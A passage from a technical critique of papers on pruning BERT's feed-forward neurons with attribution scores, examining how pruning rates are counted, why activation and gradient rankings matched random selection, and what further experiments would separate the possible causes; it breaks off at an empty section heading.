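Prefix-tuning is the fairest comparison, since *SKIP* is prefix-tuning with pruning added. With pruning, performance fell by about one point on the sentiment tasks with both models, changed little on AGNews and rose on MRPC. The gain on CB with BERT was tiny. The BERT accuracies for CB all fit a test set of 56 examples averaged over three runs, which would mean that *SKIP* got just one more answer right than prefix-tuning out of 168.

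The fine-tuning scores in *SKIP* are sometimes too low to serve as an upper bound. Its fine-tuned BERT-base scored 88.76% on SST-2, compared with 92.39% in *Skeleton* and 93.5% on the official test set in Devlin and colleagues' results.

### How many parameters does a rate of 65% remove?

The highest pruning rate in *Skeleton* is 65%. In the latest version, Yang and colleagues say this rate removes 55 million parameters. BERT's FFNs contain 56.6 million weights, so deleting 55 million would remove almost all of them.

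If 65% is a share of the FFN neurons, fewer than 55 million weights are removed. There are 46,080 candidates, counting intermediate neurons and outputs, and 65% of them is 29,952. If the removals are spread evenly over both kinds and all layers, each layer keeps 35% of its first matrix. It also keeps 35% of the rows and 35% of the columns of its second matrix, or about 12% of that matrix's weights. Together the matrices lose 76% of their weights, or 43 million. Removing 29,952 neurons can eliminate at most 49.5 million weights. This requires removing every intermediate neuron in nine layers and every output in the other three, which would leave no FFN able to process its input.

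The figure of 55 million is probably a share of all the weights in the 12 layers. The attention parts hold another 28.3 million weights, which brings the total to 84.9 million, and 65% of that is 55.2 million. This is a reconstruction from BERT's dimensions, and Yang and colleagues do not describe the calculation. The range of rates in their search is also evidence that the rate is not a share of this total. FFN weights make up two-thirds of it, so a method that prunes only FFNs could never remove more than 67%, yet the search allows rates up to 100%.

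The reported speed-ups offer a rough check. If running time were proportional to the number of weights in the layers, the possible readings would give these results:

| What the rate is a share of | Weights removed at 36.7% | Expected speed-up | Weights removed at 65% | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate neurons only | 20.8 million | 1.32 | 36.8 million | 1.77 |
| All FFN neurons, spread evenly | 27.4 million | 1.48 | 43.2 million | 2.04 |
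| All weights in the 12 layers | 31.2 million | 1.58 | 55.2 million | 2.86 |

The measured speed-up was 1.29 on SST-2, where the rate was 36.7%, and the highest for any task was 1.73. Both are closest to the estimates in the first row and furthest from those in the third. Real speed-ups should be somewhat lower than the estimates, because pruning the FFNs does not speed up the comparison of tokens with one another, and putting zeros back takes time. The timings therefore do not show whether the first or the second row is right, but they do not support 55 million.

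*SKIP* has a similar problem. Its abstract reports pruning 52% of the parameters, but all the FFN weights together make up only 51% of BERT-base. The 52% matches the pruning rate for RoBERTa on CB and is more likely a share of neurons. According to the second row of the table, the pruned BERT for SST-2 has lost about a quarter of the whole model's parameters.

### Pruning attention instead

The procedure can also prune the attention parts, which use four 768 by 768 matrices in each layer. Three produce the queries, keys and values that determine what each token takes from the others, and the fourth combines the results. In *Skeleton*, Yang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons from four groups of layers in turn: all layers, attention only, FFNs only, and FFNs together with the fourth attention matrix. Pruning only the FFNs gave the best combination of accuracy and speed on SST-2 and IMDB.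 *SKIP* had let the search choose a separate rate for each group, and pruning the FFNs had also worked best there, removing more neurons and producing a faster model on IMDB and MRPC.

Pruning FFN neurons speeds up BERT more than pruning attention neurons, largely because Yang and colleagues put zeros back in the output of every pruned attention matrix. They do this because BERT computes attention in 12 separate heads of 64 numbers each, and free deletion could leave heads of different sizes or remove some entirely. If they delete a coordinate of the keys, the queries still compute the matching coordinate and multiply it by zero. Pruning 30% of the attention neurons therefore removes only 30% of the attention weights, or 8.5 million. Pruning 30% of the FFN neurons removes about 23 million weights, because each deleted intermediate neuron also shortens the next matrix. Deleting the matching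 query and key coordinates together would narrow this gap.

The difference in accuracy is harder to explain by the number of weights removed, since the FFN group lost more weights and still did well. It suggests that BERT has more neurons to spare in its FFNs than in its attention parts, at least for judging film reviews.

### High pruning rates on a task the model has not learned

The largest speed-ups for BERT-base in *Skeleton* are 1.73 on MRPC and 1.72 on CB, compared with about 1.3 on the sentiment tasks. RoBERTa shows the same pattern, with 1.39 and 1.53 on MRPC and CB, and 1.18 and 1.23 on the sentiment tasks. By the estimate above, a speed-up of 1.73 requires removing at least half the FFN neurons. The accuracy on MRPC suggests that the larger speed-ups have a cause other than sentence comparison needing fewer neurons than judging a review.

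In the revised experiments, that accuracy is only about 67% to 68%. Wang and colleagues note that 68% of the MRPC pairs have the label "equivalent", so a model that always gave this answer would do equally well. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) lists a score of 0.75 for always choosing the more common label on the validation set. That score is the average of accuracy and F1, which combines the share of "equivalent" answers that are right with the share of equivalent pairs the model finds. Always answering "equivalent" with 68% accuracy gives an F1 of 0.81, so the average is about 0.75. The official test set has 1,725 pairs, so chance alone would shift an accuracy near 67% by about one percentage point in either direction.

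BERT can learn this task, since fine-tuning reached 84.52% in *SKIP*. But the prompt-tuned model seems to have learned little beyond the more common answer, so pruning can hardly make it worse. As long as the remaining neurons still favour "equivalent", accuracy stays near 68%, the search counts each deletion as a success, and the pruning rate rises. The rate then measures how little of BERT is needed to keep giving that answer. In *SKIP*, where prefix-tuning had reached 76.81% on MRPC, the search removed only 19% of the neurons despite its much looser margin.

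SST-2 and IMDB avoid this problem. Giving the same answer every time scores only about 50% on them, so a pruned model that scores 89% must still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

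## What happened when attribution was compared with activation, gradient and random selection?

Attribution gave the highest accuracy on both SST-2 and IMDB, while activation and gradient did no better than random selection. Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on BERT-base and removed 50% of the FFN neurons with each method.

### The four methods

The activation method sums a neuron's activations over a dataset. The gradient method sums the neuron's gradients while BERT predicts the correct labels. Random selection takes neurons without regard to what they do.

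| Method | Score of a neuron | Uses the labels | Treatment of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | sum of h | no | positive and negative values can cancel |
| Gradient | sum of g | yes | positive and negative values can cancel |
| Attribution | sum of the absolute value of h × g, averaged over the tokens of each review | yes | all values count as positive |
| Random | none | no | none |

Yang and colleagues do not say whether the two baseline sums cover the same 20 reviews as the attribution score, or whether they average over the tokens of each review first. Without averaging, a review of 200 tokens would count 20 times as much as a phrase of ten. They also do not say whether the trained prompt was in place when they recorded the activations. This matters most for the activation method, which ignores the labels and so can reflect the task only through the prompt.

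Half of the 46,080 candidates is 23,040 neurons. If a method spreads its deletions evenly, each layer keeps half of its first matrix and a quarter of its second, so the model keeps about 21 million of its 56.6 million FFN weights. Yang and colleagues then trained the prompt on the smaller model for 50 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, about 60,000 for SST-2 and 22,500 for IMDB after they set aside a tenth for validation. They ran three trials and plotted the mean accuracy at each epoch, with one standard deviation on either side.

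### The result

Yang and colleagues call it surprising that activation and gradient performed worse than random selection. They present the comparison only as a graph, without a table of final accuracies or a significance test.

The graph's vertical axis runs from 76% to 88%. If it covers all the curves, the best and worst methods are at most about 12 points apart, and even the worst is far above the 50% that guessing would get. In that case, the half chosen by attribution also falls slightly short of the complete model, which reached 89.36% on SST-2 and 88.56% on IMDB.

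The search for a pruning rate supports this. It always tests 50% first, but for BERT-base the final rates averaged below 40% on both datasets. The half chosen by attribution must therefore have lost more than the permitted one point of accuracy in at least one of the three runs on each dataset, and probably in all of them. With a margin of one point, that half would not meet Yang and colleagues' definition of task neurons.

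A removal rate of 50% is still sensible for comparing the methods. If every method removed only neurons that contribute little to BERT's accuracy, all four would score about the same. At 50%, they also have to remove neurons that contribute more, so accuracy depends on which ones they select.

### Which half did they keep?

Yang and colleagues write that they "prune the top 50% of task neurons" with each method. Taken literally, this means they delete the neurons that each method ranks highest. The experiment would then test whether those neurons are necessary, and the best method would be the one that left the model with the lowest accuracy.

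The rest of the paper contradicts the literal reading. In the method section, Yang and colleagues sort the neurons from highest to lowest score and keep those at the top. The algorithm in *SKIP* likewise deletes the neurons it labels irrelevant to the skill. Yang and colleagues also treat attribution's high accuracy as proof that it is the best method. If they had deleted the top half, the same result would mean that attribution gives its highest scores to the neurons BERT needs least.

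The paper uses the same wording when comparing FFNs with attention layers ("the top 30% of task neurons"), and there too it counts high accuracy as success. The phrase seems to be shorthand for pruning by the ranking. The paper's confusion over whether the pruning rate is the share removed or the share kept doesn't matter here, since both are 50%.

The same research group does use such wording literally in another paper. In *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023) scored neurons by how much they supported a model's most likely wrong answer, then deleted the highest-scoring ones. On MRPC, removing four neurons from Flan-T5-base raised its accuracy from 60.95% to 73.27%, while removing four at random gave 61.15%. Deleting the highest-scoring neurons makes sense in that study because they are harmful, whereas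 in the BERT comparison they support the correct answer.

### Scoring the neurons before the first round of tuning

Two further experiments each leave out one of the two rounds of prompt tuning.

The first experiment computed the attribution scores without tuning BERT first. It used the same model, datasets and pruning rate as the four-way comparison, again with three trials. Accuracy rose more slowly over the 50 epochs than with the usual procedure, and was lower. This would be expected if a good ranking depends on the task, since an untuned BERT does the task poorly.

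The axes of this graph start at 66% for SST-2 and 69% for IMDB, compared with 76% in the four-way comparison. Both graphs include the usual attribution method, so the lower range probably comes from the version without prior tuning. At some stage of training, that version may have done worse than a randomly selected half.

But besides changing the scores, leaving out the first round means that no trained prompt exists when training on the pruned model begins. In the usual procedure, the second round continues from the prompt trained in the first. Yang and colleagues do not say which prompt the version without a first round started from. If it started from an untrained one, that alone could explain the slow rise. The lower accuracy later in training is better evidence of a worse ranking, since the prompt had 50 epochs to catch up. A cleaner test would score the neurons with an untrained prompt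 but start the second round from a trained one.

### Leaving out the second round

The other experiment removes the same neurons as the main procedure but does not retrain the prompt afterwards.

| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons removed | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Accuracy with the second round of tuning | 89.21% | 88.65% |
| Accuracy without it | 0.0% | 48.34% |

An accuracy of 0.0% is strange for a task with two answers. If the pruned BERT had to choose between "positive" and "negative", it got every review wrong, and swapping its answers would make every one right. Damaging the model is unlikely to make it so consistently wrong.

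More probably, the pruned model produced words other than the two labels. Yang and colleagues say that they "predict output texts" at the mask, which suggests that the prediction can be any of the 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary. If a comma or the word "good" scored highest, the prediction would count as wrong. This is an inference, because they do not report which words the model produced.

The IMDB result fits the same explanation. A model that always gave the same label would be 50% accurate. If it gave that label for 97% of the reviews and some other word for the rest, its accuracy would be about 48.5%, close to the reported 48.34%. Other mixtures of answers could also produce this figure, but either way the model can no longer classify whole reviews.

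On SST-2, the pruned model may retain some sentiment information despite scoring 0.0%. It might still score "positive" above "negative" for favourable reviews, but score a third word above both. Comparing only the scores of the two label words would show whether this is the case. If it is, the second round of tuning mainly has to raise the label words above the other words. If the information is gone, the new prompt has to draw it from the remaining neurons in another way.

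The collapse also shows how badly scores for single neurons can predict the effect of removing many. On SST-2, the procedure deleted about 16,900 neurons that attribution ranked as the least important. The label words apparently no longer came first afterwards, although the score estimates how much each neuron affects the model's output for the correct label and so should spare the neurons those words depend on.

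Removing a third of the neurons does not always do this much damage. In *SKIP*, the search removed 39.3% of the neurons for SST-2 and let the score drop by at most 20 points before the second round of tuning, so a model that scored about 91% before removal must have stayed above roughly 70% without retraining. *SKIP* used the signed score and prefix-tuning, whose trained vectors in every layer may make a model less dependent on any one group of neurons. The two versions of the paper do not show which of these differences matters.

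The accuracies in the four-way comparison therefore measure how well a newly trained prompt can use each half of BERT, not how much of the original computation that half preserves. Yang and colleagues report accuracy without retraining only for attribution, so we cannot tell whether a random selection of the same size would have done better or worse before retraining.

### Three trials on two datasets

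The comparison covers one model, one pruning rate and two datasets of film reviews, with three trials of each method, which give only a rough idea of how much the results vary. The graph shows one standard deviation around each mean, but with three trials a 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 times as wide. If two methods had equal standard deviations, their means would have to differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level.

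Attribution came first on both datasets. If all four methods were equally good, that would happen by luck one time in 16, even before considering the size of its lead. The finding that activation and gradient are no better than random selection is weaker, because small differences are hard to detect with so few trials. If results typically varied by one point between trials, activation could really be two points better than random selection and still fail the test.

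The trials for random selection should also differ in which neurons are drawn. If Yang and colleagues drew one set of neurons and trained the prompt on it three times, the standard deviation does not include the variation from the choice of neurons. They do not say whether they drew a new set for each trial.

Testing a wider range of pruning rates would also help. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers and argue that a pruning method should be judged by its accuracy across a range of network sizes. They report that many methods beat random pruning when they remove a large part of the network, but not always when they remove a small part. The four methods may therefore rank differently at 50% than at the 35% to 40% that Yang and colleagues use for these tasks.

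By the standards of this literature, a comparison with three alternatives is fairly thorough. Blalock and colleagues found that over a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier method, and another quarter compared it with only one. But the BERT comparison omits a common and effective baseline, which is to delete the weights closest to zero. For whole neurons, this would mean ranking them by the size of their weights, which needs no reviews or labels.

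### Choosing neurons and choosing layers

The attribution ranking covers all 12 layers at once, so it determines how many neurons each layer keeps as well as which ones. By contrast, randomly removing half of all candidate neurons would remove about 1,920 of the 3,840 in each layer, rarely differing from that by more than 60.

This difference could account for part of attribution's lead. Blalock and colleagues report that pruning the same share of every layer tends to work worse than choosing more carefully how much to prune from each. If BERT needs most of the neurons in some layers and few in others, a method that found the right number for each layer could beat random selection even if it then chose the neurons within each layer at random.

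Blalock and colleagues recommend a random baseline that removes the same share of each layer as the method under test. For BERT, this would mean randomly selecting as many neurons in each layer as attribution keeps there. Attribution could then beat this baseline only if its scores distinguished between neurons in the same layer. Yang and colleagues say only that their baseline selects neurons randomly, so it may not match the number attribution keeps in each layer.

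### The product and the absolute value

Attribution differs from the activation and gradient baselines in two ways. It multiplies the two quantities, and it takes the absolute value before adding up the results. There are six possible scores, of which Yang and colleagues compared three:

| | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | compared | not compared |
| Gradient | compared | not compared |
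| Activation × gradient | not compared | compared |

The comparison therefore cannot show whether attribution did better because of the product, the absolute value or both. The two baselines may have done badly partly because positive and negative values cancel in their sums. Testing the three missing scores would separate these explanations and take almost no extra computation, because all the scores can be calculated from the same forward and backward passes.

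In an earlier study, *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) ranked the neurons of T5-base by the absolute value of their activation. They found "almost no performance difference" between this ranking and random pruning, averaged over five trials. They did not retrain the model after pruning, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the result makes it less likely that the activation method failed in BERT only because it kept the signs. The T5 study did not test a ranking by gradient alone, so the same question remains open for the gradient method.

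## Why can activation and gradient rankings do no better than chance?

*Unplug and Play Language Models* (Yang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) does not explain why the activation and gradient rankings failed. There are four plausible causes. Activation and gradient each measure only one factor of a neuron's effect. Both depend on the scale of the neuron's output, which is partly arbitrary. Positive and negative values can cancel when summed. And typical values may differ so much between layers that using a single ranking removes nearly all the neurons in some layers.

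Small examples prove that each of these can spoil a ranking. It is only a hypothesis that any of them did so in BERT, because Yang and colleagues report neither the scores nor how many neurons each method kept in each layer.

### Four neurons and two reviews

In this example with invented numbers, a model has four neurons and can keep only two. It reads one positive and one negative review, each a single token long. The gradient is always that of the correct label's score, which is the score for "positive" on the first review and "negative" on the second.

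| | Activation, positive review | Activation, negative review | Gradient, positive review | Gradient, negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Neuron B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron D | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Neuron C detects positive sentiment. It is active only on the positive review, where it raises the score for "positive". The other three neurons have the same activation on both reviews, so their values contain no information about which review is which.

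| | Summed activation | Summed gradient | Summed absolute gradient | Attribution (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Neuron D | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Kept | A and D | B and D | B and C | C and B |

Ranking neurons by either summed activation or summed gradient leads to deleting the sentiment detector, while attribution ranks it first. Deleting A and D lowers the correct score on the positive review by an estimated 0.08, to first order, while deleting B and C lowers it by an estimated 2.1.

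Ranking by the summed absolute gradient keeps the same two neurons as attribution. In this example, then, the gradient ranking fails only because positive and negative gradients cancel, and fixing it doesn't require the activations. Taking the absolute value after summing would not work, because C's gradients sum to zero. The same change would not fix the activation ranking, because none of the activations is negative.

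### One factor out of two

Ranking by h alone gives the right order only if g is about the same for every neuron or tends to grow with h. Neuron A is ranked too high because it is very active but hardly affects the answer. Ranking by gradient alone puts neuron B too high, since its gradient is large but it is barely active.

By itself, this predicts a mediocre ranking that is still better than chance. Suppose the sizes of h and g vary independently across neurons, and equally widely on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of either factor would then have a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the product. If the gradient varied five times as widely as the activation, the correlation would fall to 0.20 for the activation but rise to 0.98 for the gradient. Both rankings can do badly only if neurons with large activations tend to have small gradients. If the two logarithms had a correlation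 of −0.9, each would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the logarithm of the product.

How well activation predicts a feature map's importance varies widely between image networks. Molchanov and colleagues removed each feature map in turn, recorded how much the loss changed, and compared the resulting order with several rankings that take less computation. On their scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Within layers, average activation scored between 0.51 and 0.65 for two networks adapted to recognise birds or flowers. But it scored only 0.09 for AlexNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where activation times gradient scored 0.58. These networks use ReLU, so their feature maps have no negative values to cancel, and the scores compare feature maps only within layers. Activation can therefore come close to chance even without cancellation or differences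 between layers.

An active neuron may also carry information that the model ignores. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons that encode grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, in a multilingual version of BERT. Each neuron was one of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector after layer 2, 7 or 12. They compared three rankings. Linear and Gaussian come from probes, small separate classifiers trained to read the property from the vector. Probeless ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between labels.

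Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the highest-ranked neurons. They shifted these neurons from their typical values for one label towards those for another, and counted how often the predicted word changed only in the intended way, such as from "sleeps" to "slept". The Gaussian probe generally read the properties most accurately, but its ranking did poorly in this test. For singular and plural in Spanish at layer 12, shifting 140 neurons from the Gaussian ranking produced the intended change in 16% of predictions, compared with 40% when shifting 80 neurons from the Probeless ranking.

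So a neuron can encode a property without the model relying on it, and an activation ranking may keep such neurons. But Probeless also uses only activations, and in most cases it was the best of the three at finding neurons that the model uses. It compares activations between labels, while Yang and colleagues add them up over all the reviews. In the four-neuron example, Probeless would give C a score of 2 and the other three 0. The BERT baseline may have failed because adding up the activations discards label information, in which case a better use of the same activations might have worked.

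An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, also suggests that neither activation nor gradient alone identifies the neurons that matter. Its author compared a prompt about Dallas with one about San Francisco and multiplied each neuron's change in activation by its gradient. Copying the activations of the neurons with the highest products moved the model's answer from Austin towards Sacramento. The author reports that many neurons had a high gradient but barely changed, or changed a lot but had a tiny gradient, and that neither kind was responsible for the shift. This is weak evidence, because the controls did not rank neurons by gradient alone or by change in activation alone.

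### The same neuron in different units

Multiply a neuron's output by a constant c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The next part of the model receives the same contribution as before, so every answer stays the same. The activation is now c times as large, and the gradient is 1/c times as large. Their product has not changed:

(c × h) × (g / c) = h × g.

Applying this to neuron C with c = 200 changes its activations to 400 and 0 and its gradients to 0.005 and −0.005. C now ranks first by summed activation instead of third. C's summed absolute gradient falls from 2 to 0.01, which ranks it last. Its attribution score is still 2. Taking absolute values therefore fixes the gradient ranking only if the neurons happen to have suitable units.

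The rescaling arithmetic is certain, but it applies only partly to BERT. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by a positive c multiplies its output by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then leaves the network's function unchanged, so training could arrive at the same function with the neuron at many different scales. With GELU, the output scales this way only for large positive inputs. Doubling an input of 3 roughly doubles the output, from 2.996 to 6.000, but doubling an input of 0.5 multiplies the output by 2.4, from 0.35 to 0.84. GELU thus ties each intermediate neuron to a certain scale. The 768 output neurons of each FFN have no outgoing weights of their own to divide, because BERT adds their outputs directly to the token's vector.

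The hypothesis is that outgoing weights still differ widely between BERT's intermediate neurons, so many neurons have large activations and small gradients, or the reverse. This would produce the negative relation between activation and gradient size needed to make both rankings fail. Checking it requires only the lengths of the rows of W₂ and the correlation between the sizes of the activations h and the gradients g.

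### Signs that cancel

The gradient method computes gradients for the correct label, so a neuron that raises the score for "positive" and lowers the score for "negative" gets a positive gradient on positive reviews and a negative one on negative reviews.

A little algebra shows what remains in the sum. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation changes the score for "positive" at the rate s + d and the score for "negative" at the rate s − d. The shared part, s, moves both scores together. Only the opposing part, d, affects which label wins. If these rates are the same on every review, and half of the n reviews are positive, then

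sum of gradients = (n/2)(s + d) + (n/2)(s − d) = n × s.

The opposing part cancels completely, so the ranking orders the neurons by the shared part, which does not affect the choice between the labels. For neuron C, the shared part s is 0 and the opposing part d is 1.

Either of attribution's two changes can repair this. The sum of the absolute gradients is n times the larger of |s| and |d|, so a neuron with a large opposing part gets a high score. Multiplying by the activation also helps, even with the signs left in. If the neuron's activation is h₊ on positive reviews and h₋ on negative ones, then

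sum of products = (n/2)[s(h₊ + h₋) + d(h₊ − h₋)].

The last term is large for a neuron that is more active on the reviews whose label it supports, as C is.

BERT is not linear, so the rates vary from review to review and the cancellation would be only partial. The reviews may also be unevenly split. With 12 positive and 8 negative reviews, the gradients would sum to 20s + 4d. Neurons that push towards "positive" would then move up the ranking and those that push towards "negative" would move down, although the model needs both.

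Signed scores can also weaken a ranking for a reason unrelated to the labels. Pruning deletes the neurons with the lowest scores, so it deletes a neuron with a large negative total before one with a total near zero. If the gradient totals are spread symmetrically around zero, pruning half of the neurons keeps those with positive totals and deletes those with negative totals. For each influential neuron it keeps, it deletes an equally influential one, so on average it keeps half of the influential neurons, as random selection does. A signed ranking with symmetric scores should therefore perform at chance at a pruning rate of 50%, as the gradient ranking did.

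The same can happen to activations in the FFN outputs, which can be positive or negative. GELU keeps the activations of intermediate neurons from falling below about −0.17, but small negative values can still add up. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one token of a 50-token review and −0.1 on the other 49. Its total is −2.9, so it ranks below a neuron that stays at zero, even though deleting the zero neuron would change nothing. With absolute values, the totals are 6.9 and 0, and the first neuron ranks higher, as it should.

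Signs more plausibly explain the poor result of the gradient ranking than that of the activation ranking, because pruning by absolute activation had already done no better than random pruning in T5.

### Layers on different scales

Random selection keeps about 1,536 of the 3,072 intermediate neurons in each layer, but a raw ranking across all 12 layers can keep far more in some layers than in others.

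Suppose two layers each have 3,072 neurons with exponentially distributed scores, and the scores in one layer are typically four times as large as those in the other. Keeping the top half of the combined list leaves about 2,226 neurons in the layer with larger scores and 846 in the other. If the scores are ten times as large, the numbers are about 2,565 and 507. The layer with smaller scores loses most of its neurons even if they matter just as much.

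In the extreme case, a ranking can delete an entire layer. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, call this layer-collapse. They pruned image networks before training. Ranking weights by size emptied the widest layers first, while two gradient-based methods first emptied the layers with the most weights. Random pruning removed the same share of weights from each layer. Once a whole layer is gone, no signal can pass through these networks, and training cannot repair them.

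BERT would be damaged less, because each token's vector would still reach the next layer even if a ranking selected all of a layer's FFN neurons for deletion. BERT's 12 FFNs also have the same shape, so differences in size cannot cause an imbalance between them, though typical activations and gradients could still differ between layers.

Molchanov and colleagues measured how much this matters in VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers that they adapted to recognise bird species. The figures are again correlations with the order found by removing each feature map in turn. For the last column, they divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer.

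| | Within layers | Across layers, raw | Across layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Without rescaling, activation ranked the middle layers too high, and the product ranked the first layers too high. Rescaling corrected both rankings. The lack of rescaling affected the product more than activation, and the product was the worse of the two for ranking across layers. Yang and colleagues describe no rescaling of the attribution scores, so if BERT behaved like VGG-16, the attribution ranking should have been affected most.

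Differences between layers can therefore explain the result in BERT only if they distort activation and gradient much more than their product. Theory gives some reason to expect this. Tanaka and colleagues proved that in a simple network with ReLU-like functions and no bias terms, the signed products of weight and gradient add up to the same total in every layer. The same holds for activation times gradient, but the total of either factor alone can vary between layers. The proof does not cover BERT, which uses GELU and lets signals bypass the FFNs. The BERT score also takes absolute values, which need not add up to the same total in every layer. Even equal totals would not make individual scores comparable if layers differ in width, as they do in VGG-16.

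An even split across layers is not necessarily the best one either. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, the neurons whose loss does the most damage to large language models are concentrated in the outer layers, particularly in the second matrix of the FFN, so it would be right for a ranking to keep more neurons in those layers.

### Keystone neurons

High activation sometimes identifies neurons that a model cannot do without. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons, which they call keystone neurons, in language models of 0.5 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and an arithmetic problem in Chinese. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation over the tokens the model generated. They then selected the neurons that were among the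 most active in their own weight matrix on all four prompts, and switched off the highest-ranked ones until the model failed.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 keystone neurons, 0.007% of its neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.3% to 70.6%. Removing the neurons with the largest weights lowered it to 67.6%. Ji and colleagues had to remove about 144,000 random neurons before all four scores fell to zero.

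A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, so the model must have stopped giving answers in a form that can be scored. This can happen without the model losing its command of language. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores also fell to zero, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was damaged much more, with perplexity rising from 11.8 to 522. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports a similar failure after removing only four neurons from LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that handles images and text.

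This is compatible with activation ranking failing in BERT, because the two rankings differ. Ji and colleagues used absolute values, ranked neurons within each matrix and examined only the very top of the ranking. With a signed sum, a keystone neuron with a large negative activation would rank at the bottom and be deleted first. They also looked for neurons that every task needs. An activation ranking of BERT could keep all such neurons and still fill most of its 23,040 places with neurons that don't contribute to the sentiment task.

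Random selection worked, which limits how far the finding can apply to BERT. If BERT had 30 keystone neurons in its FFNs, a random half would contain all of them about once in a billion draws. Yet the random halves could still classify reviews with a retrained prompt. Either BERT's FFNs have no keystone neurons, or losing some of them does little harm, or a new prompt can make up for the loss.

Ranking neurons by activation might even identify important ones that attribution misses. When Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of all the keystone neurons by a common factor, performance changed little for factors very close to 1 but fell steeply further away in either direction. The slope of such a curve is near zero at 1, so activation times gradient would underestimate the effect of removing the neurons. However, Ji and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, and they plotted benchmark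 accuracy, while the score for a label may behave differently.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A larger version of the original comparison could distinguish between these causes. It would rank neurons by each of the six scores (activation, gradient and their product, each signed and absolute), both within layers and across them, which gives 12 ways to choose half of the neurons. Ranking within layers would keep the top half of the intermediate neurons and the top half of the outputs in every layer, giving every method the same even split as random selection.

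| Suspected cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing factor, or units | Absolute activation and absolute gradient against the absolute product, all within layers | The product is clearly ahead |
| Cancelling signs | Signed against absolute gradient, within layers | The absolute gradient is clearly ahead |
| Layers on different scales | Each score within layers against the same score across layers | The ranking within layers is clearly ahead |

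Another score is needed to tell whether absolute activation ranks neurons poorly because it leaves out the gradient, because neurons have different units, or both. For the intermediate neurons, this score could be the absolute activation multiplied by the length of the neuron's row of outgoing weights. The constant c cancels, as it does in the attribution score, but the new score still doesn't measure whether the rest of BERT uses the neuron's contribution. If it did much better than absolute activation, units would be part of the problem. If it still did worse than the product of activation and gradient, the missing gradient would matter too.

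All the scores should come from the same 20 reviews, ten of each label, with the trained prompt in place. Training a new prompt on each pruned model takes the most compute. Testing thirteen scores and a random baseline, with five trials of each on each of two datasets, would take 140 training runs, while the original comparison took 24.

Some of the possible explanations can be checked without any training. Counting the neurons that each method keeps in each layer would show whether the activation or gradient ranking removes nearly all of any layer's neurons. A plot of the summed gradients would show whether they are symmetric around zero. A third check is to count how many of the neurons selected by attribution are also kept by each of the other methods. Two unrelated halves share about 50% of their neurons, so an overlap near 50% would mean that the other ranking is no closer to attribution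 than a random selection is.

The most informative experiment would be to rank neurons within each layer by absolute gradient. If this worked as well as attribution, attribution's advantage in BERT would come from how the scores are added up and compared, and multiplying by the activation would be unnecessary.

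## Why does a random half of the neurons do so well?

A random half of BERT's FFN neurons contains about half of any large group that matters for a task. Half the group can be enough, either because the remaining neurons can substitute for the removed ones or because the training after pruning compensates for their removal. In either case, a good ranking can tie with random selection. So the tie at 50% is weaker evidence against the activation and gradient rankings than it seems.

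### What a random half contains

Suppose 1,000 of the 46,080 candidate neurons help with sentiment. A random half keeps 500 of them on average, and 95% of random halves keep between 469 and 531. But the probability of keeping all of k particular neurons is only about 1/2ᵏ, which is 1 in 8 for three neurons and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Random halves would therefore rarely work if BERT needed every neuron in a small group.

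If several neurons carry the same information and any one of them is enough, random pruning loses that information only if it deletes every copy. The table gives the probability that all copies are deleted.

| Copies | 50% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1% | 12% |

With ten copies, a random half almost always keeps the information, but a random tenth loses it in about one draw out of three.

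A perfect ranking can tie with random selection when many neurons are redundant. Suppose 200 neurons carry the same information about sentiment, any ten of them are enough, and the ranking puts all 200 at the top. The top half of the ranking contains all 200 and a random half contains about 100, so both models classify equally well. The ranking would do better only if pruning left random selection with fewer than ten.

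### Neurons with substitutes

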